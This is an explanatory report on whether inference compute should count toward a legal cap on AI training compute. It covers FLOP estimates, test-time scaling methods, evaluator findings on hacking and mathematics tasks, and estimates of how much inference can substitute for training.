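# Whether Inference Compute Should Count Against a Cap on AI Training Compute

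## What does a training cap limit, and why does inference matter to it?

A training cap is a legal limit on the computation a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Such caps appear in proposals for an international halt to the development of AI that would outthink people. Once a model exists, its owner can often get better results by using more computation each time it runs, and a cap on training alone does not limit that later use. Lawmakers could count the later computation toward the training total, limit it in some other way, or decide that it needs no limit.

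Most of the models at issue are large language models, programs that read and write text. Such a model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds in text as a stream of tokens, each roughly three-quarters of an English word. The model predicts each next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make later predictions slightly more accurate. A large run processes trillions of tokens. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for example by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the software strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Inference means running the model without changing its parameters. The model takes in a request and produces a reply one token at a time.

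Both activities come down to multiplying and adding numbers. One such multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them. A model's training compute is the total FLOP that went into producing it, post-training included. Inference compute is the FLOP that running it takes, for whatever purpose. Two rules of thumb give the figures closely enough for most arguments about caps:

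training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens handled

The 2 is there because, for each token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum. Training needs that same forward calculation and then a backward one, which works out how much each parameter contributed to the error. The backward calculation takes about twice as much arithmetic, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6. Both formulas count only active parameters because many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them at a time. Both formulas underestimate the compute for very long texts because they leave out the extra work those texts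 require.

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 1.67 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.67 × 10^12, or about 10^24 FLOP, and the model then uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it processes. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice, would need some 80 years for the training, so a developer would use a thousand of them for a month. A reply of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, or half a second on one chip. After 5 trillion tokens, though, the model has used as much compute in running as it did in training. That is three times the number of tokens it trained on, and the factor of three holds for a model of any size because the parameter count appears in both formulas and cancels.

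### Why training compute became the thing to cap

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, contains the most detailed draft of a training cap. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do so safely. Its strictest threshold prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the size of the example model's. People could keep using existing AI. Chapter 8 of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) also proposes compute caps, but to keep artificial general intelligence from being built at all.

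Supporters of both proposals fear capability, and they count FLOP because capability is hard to measure in advance. A developer can work out the training compute of a planned run from two numbers before the run begins, when there is no model to test yet. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) explains why training compute seemed a fair stand-in for capability. For years models gained ability fairly predictably as developers trained them with more compute and data, and the most worrying abilities seemed likely to appear first in the most capable models. A FLOP threshold would therefore cover a handful of systems without restricting the rest of the industry. Scher and colleagues point out that frontier training also takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors have some hope of finding.

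Training compute was never an exact proxy for capability, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same FLOP. This is why Scher and colleagues want restrictions on research as well as on training. Ord notes that researchers have argued fiercely over how useful compute thresholds are, and that governments adopted them because they had no workable alternative.

Test-time scaling, which means spending more inference compute on a task to get a better result from the same model, further weakens training compute as a proxy. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, it published a chart showing that scores on a hard mathematics test rose both with more compute for reinforcement learning and with more time for the finished model to compute on each problem. Ord illustrates the consequence for thresholds with a model trained on 10^24 FLOP, which might perform like one trained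 on 10^27 FLOP if given 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Its recorded training compute would still be 10^24 FLOP. For the example model, that increase in inference would turn a 1,000-token reply into 10 million tokens, which would take one H100 about 80 minutes.

Actual models may not be able to use so much extra inference. Ord himself says that current techniques often reach a point beyond which more compute no longer helps. Ruiloba Portilla, who wrote his analysis on a fellowship at MIRI, compared benchmark scores for models released in successive half-years and found diminishing returns in every period. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given inference budget. He concludes that training thresholds remain useful, though he also finds that on most of the benchmarks the token budget at which performance peaks has grown over time. A regulator can therefore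 still learn a good deal about a model from its training compute, but less than when everyone ran a given model in much the same way.

Ten times the training compute makes a model better across all tasks, and usually more expensive to run on all of them, whereas extra inference goes only to the tasks that somebody picks. Ord worries about a user who cares about only a few tasks, such as finding out how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and who can afford to spend heavily on them. Scaling up broad use this way is much harder, because if every task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can carry out only 1% as many tasks.

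### Inference at deployment and inference during training

Ord distinguishes two uses of extra inference that a regulator would have to treat differently. The first is inference at deployment, the computation a company uses to serve a request. The second is inference during training, in which the developer runs a model at length on problems and trains a model on the results. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have made o3 partly by running o1 many times to generate training data.

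A cap can cover inference during training more easily than inference during deployment. Ord reads the European Union's AI Act as already counting inference during training as training compute, and a treaty that limits the total FLOP used to produce a model could do the same. Those rules would still leave out deployment compute, which is inference spent on tasks for users or the developer's own staff rather than on making training data.

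The line between training and inference is less clear in practice than in the definition, because a company can answer a customer today and decide next month to train on the answer. Larsen and Dean (2026) allow for this in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which includes a sample form for AI companies to disclose how they use their chips. The form assigns 19% of the company's compute to serving customers and separately records that the company trained on 2% of that.

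A law could address this gap in four ways. It could set a single ceiling on the sum of a model's training and inference compute. It could cap only training, and set the cap low enough to leave a safety margin for whatever inference can add. It could keep the training cap and separately limit the compute for each query or the FLOP/s at which each system runs. Or it could give each developer or state an aggregate budget for all its deployment compute over a period.

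### Where things stand in December 2026

No state or international agreement appears to have adopted any of these, or a cap on training compute by itself. Laws do use compute figures, but as thresholds that trigger duties. By Ord's account, the EU's AI Act places additional requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 FLOP, along with a revenue test, to determine which firms must meet public transparency requirements. A Biden executive order, since rescinded, required companies to report on models above that same figure. A developer that crosses one of these thresholds takes on obligations but may keep training, whereas a cap would require it to stop. The code of practice that spells out the AI Act's requirements already obliges developers to account for inference compute.

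A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is the closest thing to a prohibition before the US Congress. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, and it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

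The United States and China now have a dialogue on AI, but there is no sign that it includes a compute limit. Berkowitz (2026) reported its creation in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aims were for the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, keep human judgment in command, and alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

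Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent singled out their understanding that humans should take part in any military decision involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Washington had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips that same week, but export controls affect who can get hardware and don't limit how much compute one model may use. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, but that meeting looks unlikely to produce a cap, since Trump used the Shenzhen gathering to oppose global AI rules, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. Scher and colleagues had conceded a year earlier that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist.

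The leading American developers have started to ask for limits themselves, though they prefer measuring capability to measuring compute. On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the common benchmarks on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Letting a trained model reason for longer does not change its perplexity, so the other evaluations would have to measure any capability that extra inference adds.

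Dario Amodei, who heads the rival developer Anthropic, published his own principles for legislation on the same day. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, instead of capping compute. A capability threshold still leaves the inference problem, because somebody has to decide how much compute the model may use during the test. Ord recommends that regulators assume a large amount.

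Two other proposals from the autumn treat inference as the harmless use of compute. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, describe a plan under which, for perhaps ten years, manufacturers would make inference-only chips instead of chips that can train frontier models. Larsen and Dean would have companies move compute from research on new capabilities to uses such as serving customers; in their illustration, the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Both plans would slow the arrival of new models but greatly increase the compute available to run existing ones, and how well the plans work depends on how much more the existing models can do with that compute.

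## How does spending more compute on a task improve a model's answers?

Spending much more compute on a task with the same model means having it process more tokens, which can go into one long line of reasoning or many independent attempts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls the first method sequential scaling and the second parallel scaling. Many systems combine the two. A developer can also have a checking program steer the attempts, or divide the work among several copies of the model.

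They also explain why language model developers long made little use of either. Earlier models wrote such weak drafts that improving the drafts helped more than generating more of them. For many everyday requests, writing a correct answer was not much harder than checking one, and users wanted immediate replies.

### Longer chains of reasoning

In a chain of reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It produces each token with one pass through its parameters, and a single pass can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps. The model can read the steps it has written and build on them, so a thousand tokens of reasoning allow a much longer calculation than an immediate answer does.

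A user can get some of this benefit by asking a model to think step by step. OpenAI got more of it from o1 in 2024 by using reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length. In OpenAI's chart, o1's scores rose steadily with compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain required multiplying compute by the same factor. That December, OpenAI reported that o3 also did better on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, when allowed far more compute per puzzle. These gains are partly due to training, which taught the models to use long chains of reasoning well. For this reason, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) leaves the methods behind o1 out of its study of inference scaling.

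Recent models also act between steps. An agent, meaning a model that can use software tools, might write some code, run it, read the error message and try again. This can take millions of tokens, more than a model can take in at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) handled this limit by having the model replace earlier work with a summary whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. Most of these researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

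In a long chain of reasoning, a summary can omit something that matters later, and an early mistake can affect every step that depends on it. Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to abandon a right answer. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, McFadyen and colleagues saw models reach a correct answer and then replace it with a worse one.

### Repeated sampling

Instead of lengthening one attempt, a developer can run the same model on the same problem many times. Language models choose each token partly at random, so the attempts differ. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and so fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

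1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 36.6%, so the chance of at least one success is 63.4%. With 1,000 attempts, it is 99.996%. Compute rises in proportion to the number of attempts, so reaching that near-certainty takes 1,000 times as much compute as a single attempt.

Researchers call the measured version pass@k, or coverage. They usually generate more attempts than they need, N in all, count the number C that are correct, and work out what share of the possible sets of k attempts would include a correct one:

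pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k from the N − C wrong attempts) ÷ (ways to choose k from all N)

If one of ten attempts at a problem is correct, pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. The benchmark score is the average pass@5 over all the problems.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, ran an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, up to 250 times on each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs. It fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system of the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. The gain from repeated attempts is large, but it would have been much larger if every bug had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt. In that case, 30 attempts would have fixed more than 99% of them.

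But p varies widely from problem to problem. Suppose a model has a 2% chance on half the problems in a set and no chance on the rest. Its average is 1%, as in the example above, but 1,000 attempts at each problem will solve only half the set. Each failure makes it more likely that the problem is one the model can't solve, so someone who doesn't know which kind they have should give the next attempt less than a 1% chance. All the attempts use the same parameters, so a gap in what the model learned affects every one. Brown and colleagues found that models from one small family, Pythia, solved none of a set of competitive programming problems even after 10,000 attempts at each.

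A more recent model shows the same effect on a small scale. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. If every problem had been equally likely to be solved, two independent runs would have solved about eleven between them on average.

Higher coverage also helps only if someone can identify the correct answer among the attempts. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 answers to each of 128 mathematics word problems with a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. They then tried to select one answer per problem, either by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers. The largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A majority vote can't help when the right answer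 appears once in a thousand attempts, because a more common wrong answer will outvote it.

### Search guided by a verifier

A verifier is a program or model that accepts, rejects or scores answers. The simplest way to search with a verifier is to generate answers until one passes. More elaborate searches also score partial answers and spend more compute on the most promising ones. Game-playing programs have long searched this way. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe how AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, used a single neural network both to propose moves and to judge positions. They report that it played much more strongly when it searched than when it relied on the network's immediate choice. They also note that a game offers far fewer possible continuations than open-ended text does.

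The quality of the verifier sets a limit on what any amount of searching can achieve. Some verifiers are practically perfect. Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, comes with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Most software has nothing better than unit tests, short programs that try out a few cases, and wrong code sometimes passes them. Let p again be the chance that an attempt is correct, and f the chance that it is wrong but passes anyway. If correct attempts always pass, the first accepted answer is correct with probability

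p / (p + f)

Suppose 1% of a model's attempts are right, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. About half of the accepted answers will then be wrong, however many attempts the model makes. Spending more compute on extra attempts therefore makes the search more likely to return an answer, but doesn't make that answer more likely to be right.

Stroebl and colleagues let models retry exercises from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, until a program passed the standard unit tests. They then ran the accepted programs against a much larger hidden set of tests. Weaker models produced more false positives, meaning programs that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4o even with unlimited compute. When the researchers assigned a penalty to each faulty program,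 the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if compute was free. Later attempts go mainly to the harder exercises, where a program that passes the standard tests is more likely to be faulty.

Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, reach a similar result for the case where one language model judges another's answers. In their mathematical model, error keeps falling as the number of samples grows if the judge is good enough. With a poor judge, sampling beyond an optimal number makes the chosen answer worse. They also found such an optimum in experiments with small language models on school mathematics. In their mathematical model, the advantage of extra inference also shrank as the task became harder.

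Verification matters for a training cap because some of the tasks that worry regulators have results that are easy to check reliably. A hacker can see whether an attack on a computer system worked, so repeated attempts help a hacker much more than they help someone who wants medical advice and can't tell good advice from bad.

### Several agents in parallel

A developer can also have one copy of a model split up a job, give the parts to other copies and combine the results. Each copy then has less text to keep track of, and the job may finish sooner, though it won't necessarily use less compute in total. Delegation works badly when each step depends on the one before. There is little evidence that it gets more out of the same compute. Adamczewski and Bloom let their agent delegate to subagents in *FrontierMath Erdős*, but they report that an agent with this ability had done no better than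 a basic one on a related set of open conjectures.

Better measurements exist for copies that never communicate. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, so both used the same total number of tokens. They counted the ten attempts as a success if any of them succeeded.

| Task set | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total tokens at which ten short attempts pull ahead |
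|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (jobs on a computer's command line) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

A model can restart a short question with little compute, whereas a long task takes most of its budget to finish once. The scoring also overstates how useful the short attempts would be in practice. The two biggest gains came on the question sets without an automatic checker, where a real user would have the most trouble picking the right answer out of ten. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did slightly worse with ten short attempts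 than with one long one.

### What happens when evaluators raise the budget

Until late 2025, evaluators rarely learned much by letting an agent run longer, because most models soon got stuck. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, found that newer models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the usual ones. AISI let models spend up to 50 million tokens on each hacking exercise, and they solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. An average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10, so almost anyone with access to the model could afford one.

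Hacking is one of the tasks where extra compute helps more. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven task sets, making five attempts per task under each condition. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved FrontierMath scores by 11.7 percentage points on average, although the subset had only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. Scores rose by 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro when the budget nearly doubled from an already generous 16 million tokens, and by the same amount on HealthBench with a budget more than 600 times the usual one.

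Another way to express these gains is a time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that for the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14, at an 80% success rate. The longest task in AISI's suite takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure probably involves some extrapolation. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that in a separate study by Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when its budget rose from 2 million tokens to 10 million.

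The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend line is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models get more out of the extra compute. But progress is also clear at a fixed budget. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its suite of narrow hacking exercises, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

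### Extra compute on unsolved mathematics

Mathematics allows a stricter test, since Lean can check a proof that nobody has seen before. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, worked with the mathematician Thomas Bloom to choose 68 conjectures posed or popularised by Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 of compute or 72 hours, whichever came first. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other recent models solved none. Astra solved five across all of Epoch's attempts, which together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

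Several things changed at once, so these results are not a simple comparison of two solutions at one budget with five at eleven times that budget. The additional attempts had larger individual budgets. Epoch also varied how it set up the agent, and it tried some conjectures more often than others.

A pricing error further complicates the comparison. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software calculated the cost of the benchmark run using an older model's prices, which were about half the true rate. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had used $545 to $572. During that run Astra disproved a third conjecture at a true cost of $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because it had gone over the limit. Astra had therefore solved three of the 68 with one attempt each and a ceiling of around $550. The agent's budget display was also wrong, which may have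 affected how it paced its work.

Repeated attempts gave very uneven results. Astra succeeded in all six of its attempts at one conjecture and all four at another. It solved a third in two of four attempts, and each of two others in one of three. On 56 of the remaining conjectures, it made 172 attempts and solved nothing. Based on the published costs, the 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, so about 98% of the $220,000 went to failed attempts. A second or third attempt made the difference on a few problems near the limit of Astra's ability, but Epoch's spending on further attempts did not help with most of the list.

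Those failures don't show that the problems are beyond AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a running tally, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. The tally doesn't separate the effect of a better model from that of a bigger budget.

### Why the gains level off

For a given model and set of tasks, the curve of results against compute eventually flattens. McFadyen and colleagues say results have plateaued when ten times as many tokens would add less than one percentage point. The simplest cause is that the model has solved every task it had a fair chance of solving and has almost no chance of solving the rest. A model can also stop producing new answers well before it has used all its available tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues gave no feedback, more than 90% of the attempts on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench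 ended because the model kept submitting the same answer.

Better models plateau later on many tasks because they have some chance of solving harder problems and recover from more of their mistakes. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, plateaued earliest, while later models mostly kept improving. A very strong model may plateau because little is left to solve. In The Last Ones, a long simulated attack on a computer network, the oldest model plateaued at a low score and the newest at a high one.

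How much extra compute helps depends on the task, because extra tokens are useful only if they bring in new information or a new chance to correct an error. When a program crashes, an agent can use the error to decide where to look next. A medical question provides no such signal, and more thinking won't supply a fact the model never learned. McFadyen and colleagues tested the effect of feedback by telling models after each submission whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, this feedback raised the gain from resubmitting answers from 9.3 points to 25.2. On the more practical tasks in TerminalBench, where the agent can already see what its commands do, the effect on final success was too small to distinguish from chance.

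The point at which a model plateaus also depends on how it is tested. All these figures come from one fairly simple agent design, and McFadyen and colleagues call them a lower bound. A regulator may find that a model stops improving at 10 million tokens with today's tools, but a better agent written later could keep the same model improving for longer. This is a problem for any rule that accounts for inference by assuming a fixed plateau.

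### Larger tasks or more compute on the same task?

The number of tokens models use per task has risen a great deal since 2024. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt separates two possible reasons. A model may use more tokens to do better on a task it could already attempt, or it may take on a larger task, which would also have taken a person longer. He argues that concluding from the rise that inference has driven most of the recent progress conflates the two.

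Greenblatt separates two kinds of increase in inference spending by comparing the model's cost with what a person would charge. Suppose a model does a one-hour job worth $100 for $1 of compute, and its successor does an eight-hour job worth $800 for $8. Spending has gone up eightfold but is still 1% of the human cost. If the developer instead spends $50 on the one-hour job to make success more likely, the share rises from 1% to 50%. Greenblatt uses the term "inference scaling" only for this second kind of increase, which can't go on for long because the model soon costs more than the person.

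Greenblatt suspects that progress in 2025 came mostly from models becoming able to do larger tasks for about the same fraction of what a human would cost. He thinks the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad were an exception, and that their results probably owed a good deal to higher spending per problem. This is his informed opinion, and the data in his charts are invented to illustrate it.

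AISI's later results partly support him. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, the smallest number of tokens any agent used to complete a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would need for it. Some of the apparent gain from a bigger token budget therefore comes simply from giving agents enough tokens to finish long tasks. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

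This is probably not the full explanation, though. If horizon grew in proportion to budget, the 20-fold budget increase in AISI's hacking tests would have lengthened the horizon 20-fold, but it grew only about sevenfold. Greenblatt also describes cases with poorer returns, common where answers are easy to check, in which eight times the compute might only double the horizon. At that rate, AISI's increase would have lengthened the horizon a little under threefold. The AISI result falls between these two rates, as does Lyptus's, where five times the tokens gave 3.4 times the horizon. These comparisons are rough because they use the maximum budget rather than what the models actually used.

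If Greenblatt is broadly right, most recent progress came from better models, and an effective cap on training would slow that larger part. More inference compute would still improve existing models' answers, at a rate the next section discusses, but each model could improve only along its own curve of performance against inference compute. The AISI finding that newer models gain more from extra tokens strengthens this case, because a cap on training would also limit the gains from future inference. The argument is weaker for tasks near the edge of a current model's ability, where a somewhat larger inference budget can turn failure into success without new training, as with the Erdős conjecture that Astra solved once in three tries at a cost of $617.

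## How much training compute can inference replace?

If two models do equally well on the same tasks but one had a tenth of the training compute, that model must be making up the difference with inference. The exchange rate, r, is how many orders of magnitude of extra inference compute make up for one order of magnitude less training compute. If r is 1, the model with less training needs ten times the inference compute, and if r is 2, it needs a hundred times.

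The rate can be read off a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per task on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. A line on this graph joins all the combinations that give the same performance. In the middle, the line slopes down to the right because a better-trained model needs less inference, and r is the steepness of that slope. At the left end, the line is almost vertical because a model with too little training reaches its plateau before it reaches the required performance. At the right end, the line is flat because even the best-trained model has to process each request once.

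On the sloping part, dividing by r converts extra inference into the training compute it replaces:

log10(effective training compute) = log10(training compute) + (1/r) × log10(inference multiple)

The inference multiple is the compute a model uses on a task divided by what the same model ordinarily uses. Ord's example of a 10^24 FLOP model that performs like a 10^27 FLOP model, given 10,000 times the inference, assumes that four orders of magnitude of inference replace three of training, so r is about 1.33. Small differences in r matter a good deal at large multiples:

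| r | Gain in effective training compute from 10× inference | From 100× | From 10,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10× | 100× | 10,000× |
| 1.2 | 6.8× | 46× | 2,150× |
| 1.4 | 5.2× | 27× | 720× |
| 2 | 3.2× | 10× | 100× |

The formula stops working at the plateau, which puts the last column out of reach for many tasks.

### Measuring the rate in a board game

The cleanest measurement comes from Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing itself. The program looks ahead through possible moves and runs its neural network again for each position it examines. Jones trained all the networks with searches of 64 positions, then varied the search during play from 1 position to 512 for some of the 9×9 networks.

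Each tenfold increase in training compute let a program play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the compute per move, until the search was down to a single position. That gives r = log10(15), or about 1.2. Jones was surprised that training compute and search compute were so easy to swap, because choosing a move takes much less compute than training. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet.

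Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated and extended this experiment at Epoch AI, separating the effect of a longer search from that of a bigger network. Among weak players, slightly more than 1.6 orders of magnitude of inference replaced one of training. Among strong players, 1.1 orders of inference replaced 1.6 of training, or about 0.7 orders of inference per order of training. The tradeoff disappeared close to perfect play, which larger networks could not reach without more search. The rate more than halved within one game on one board, and Hex is an easy case because its exact rules let a program work out what any move leads to, which a language model usually can't do.

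### From games to language models

Villalobos and Atkinson studied five ways of exchanging the two kinds of compute, including repeated sampling and simply training a smaller model for longer. Their rule of thumb is that each technique saves about one order of magnitude of one kind of compute for somewhat more than one order of the other. For models like GPT-4, they expected the possible savings in training compute to depend on the type of task:

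| Type of task | Extra inference (orders of magnitude) | Training saved (orders of magnitude) | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts | 1–2 | about 1 | 1–2 |
| Tasks with several reasoning steps or separable parts | 2–3 | about 2 | 1–1.5 |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many attempts | 5–6 | 3–4 | 1.25–2 |

In these estimates, easy checking lets the exchange between inference and training compute continue much further but hardly changes its rate, so someone with a good verifier and a large budget could replace thousands of times the training compute instead of about ten times. Villalobos and Atkinson saw this only in programming and formal mathematics, but they name hacking and chip design as other candidates.

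The evidence for the largest trade-offs is thin and comes mainly from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes many candidate programs for each competition problem. When AlphaCode could submit only ten candidates, inference could usefully replace at most one order of magnitude of training compute, which took 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute. With unlimited submissions, the fitted curve suggested that six orders of inference could replace about four of training near perfect accuracy, but the curve extended over twice the range of the data. In data from a mathematics model called Minerva, results levelled off even when any correct attempt counted. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore had low confidence in the six-order figure. They also doubted that combining techniques would save more than three or four orders of training compute, since techniques that work in similar ways interfere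 with each other.

The rate also depends on the baseline. In an AlphaCode illustration, Villalobos and Atkinson describe a small model that uses extra sampling to match a model with ten times its training compute. The small model uses 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference compute than the larger model, but 3 orders more than it would without the extra sampling. Part of the gap arises because a smaller model needs fewer FLOP per token. The formula for effective training compute starts from the same model's ordinary use, so a rate measured against the larger model's inference overstates the gain.

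Other evidence comes from methods that researchers had tested for other reasons. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define the compute-equivalent gain of a technique as C′/C, where C is the compute used to train a model and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that does as well without the technique. When the technique is extra inference, the gain is the factor by which effective training compute rises. A gain of 9 from ten times the inference implies r = log10(10)/log10(9), or 1.05.

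| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference multiple | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | more than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 | below 1.05 |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a verifier | more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 | below 1.63 |
| An agent that plans, searches and learns from mistakes | more than 10 on HumanEval | about 80 | below 1.9 |

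These rates are upper limits. The published results often showed only that a model using the technique beat some larger model without it, so the true gain could be greater. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they have little confidence in any single figure. Each gain also applies only to the benchmark on which it was measured.

Some techniques in the survey added capability with little or no extra inference compute. Teaching the model Toolformer to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine took about 0.1% of its original training compute, and on some benchmarks the gain was equivalent to using more than 20 times the training compute. Better methods of choosing among AlphaCode's candidate programs gave a gain equivalent to about six times the training compute and less than doubled the inference compute. Better selection gets more out of the same attempts,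 so r can fall after a model is finished. A rate measured today may understate what the same model can do with the same inference budget in two years.

Villalobos and Atkinson treat 100 times the training compute as roughly the step between successive GPT generations, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a formula for a language model's error at predicting text that shows what the same step looks like by another measure:

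error = 1.7 + 1070 × (training compute)^(−0.155)

Increasing training compute from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP lowers the error from 1.90 to 1.80, which halves the part that more training can remove. Another hundredfold increase would halve that part again. Gundlach and colleagues take r to be 1, so in their view extra inference has the same diminishing returns as extra training.

### Spending the same total on a smaller model

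A developer could train a larger model or spend the same compute running a smaller one for longer. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared these options at equal total compute in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*.

Call the smaller model's parameters N, the number of tokens in its pre-training D_pretrain, and the number it will generate in use D_inference. By the usual rules of thumb, training takes 6 × N × D_pretrain FLOP and use takes 2 × N × D_inference. A model with M times the parameters, trained on the same text and generating the same number of tokens, multiplies both amounts by M. Let k be the multiple of ordinary inference that brings the smaller model up to the same total:

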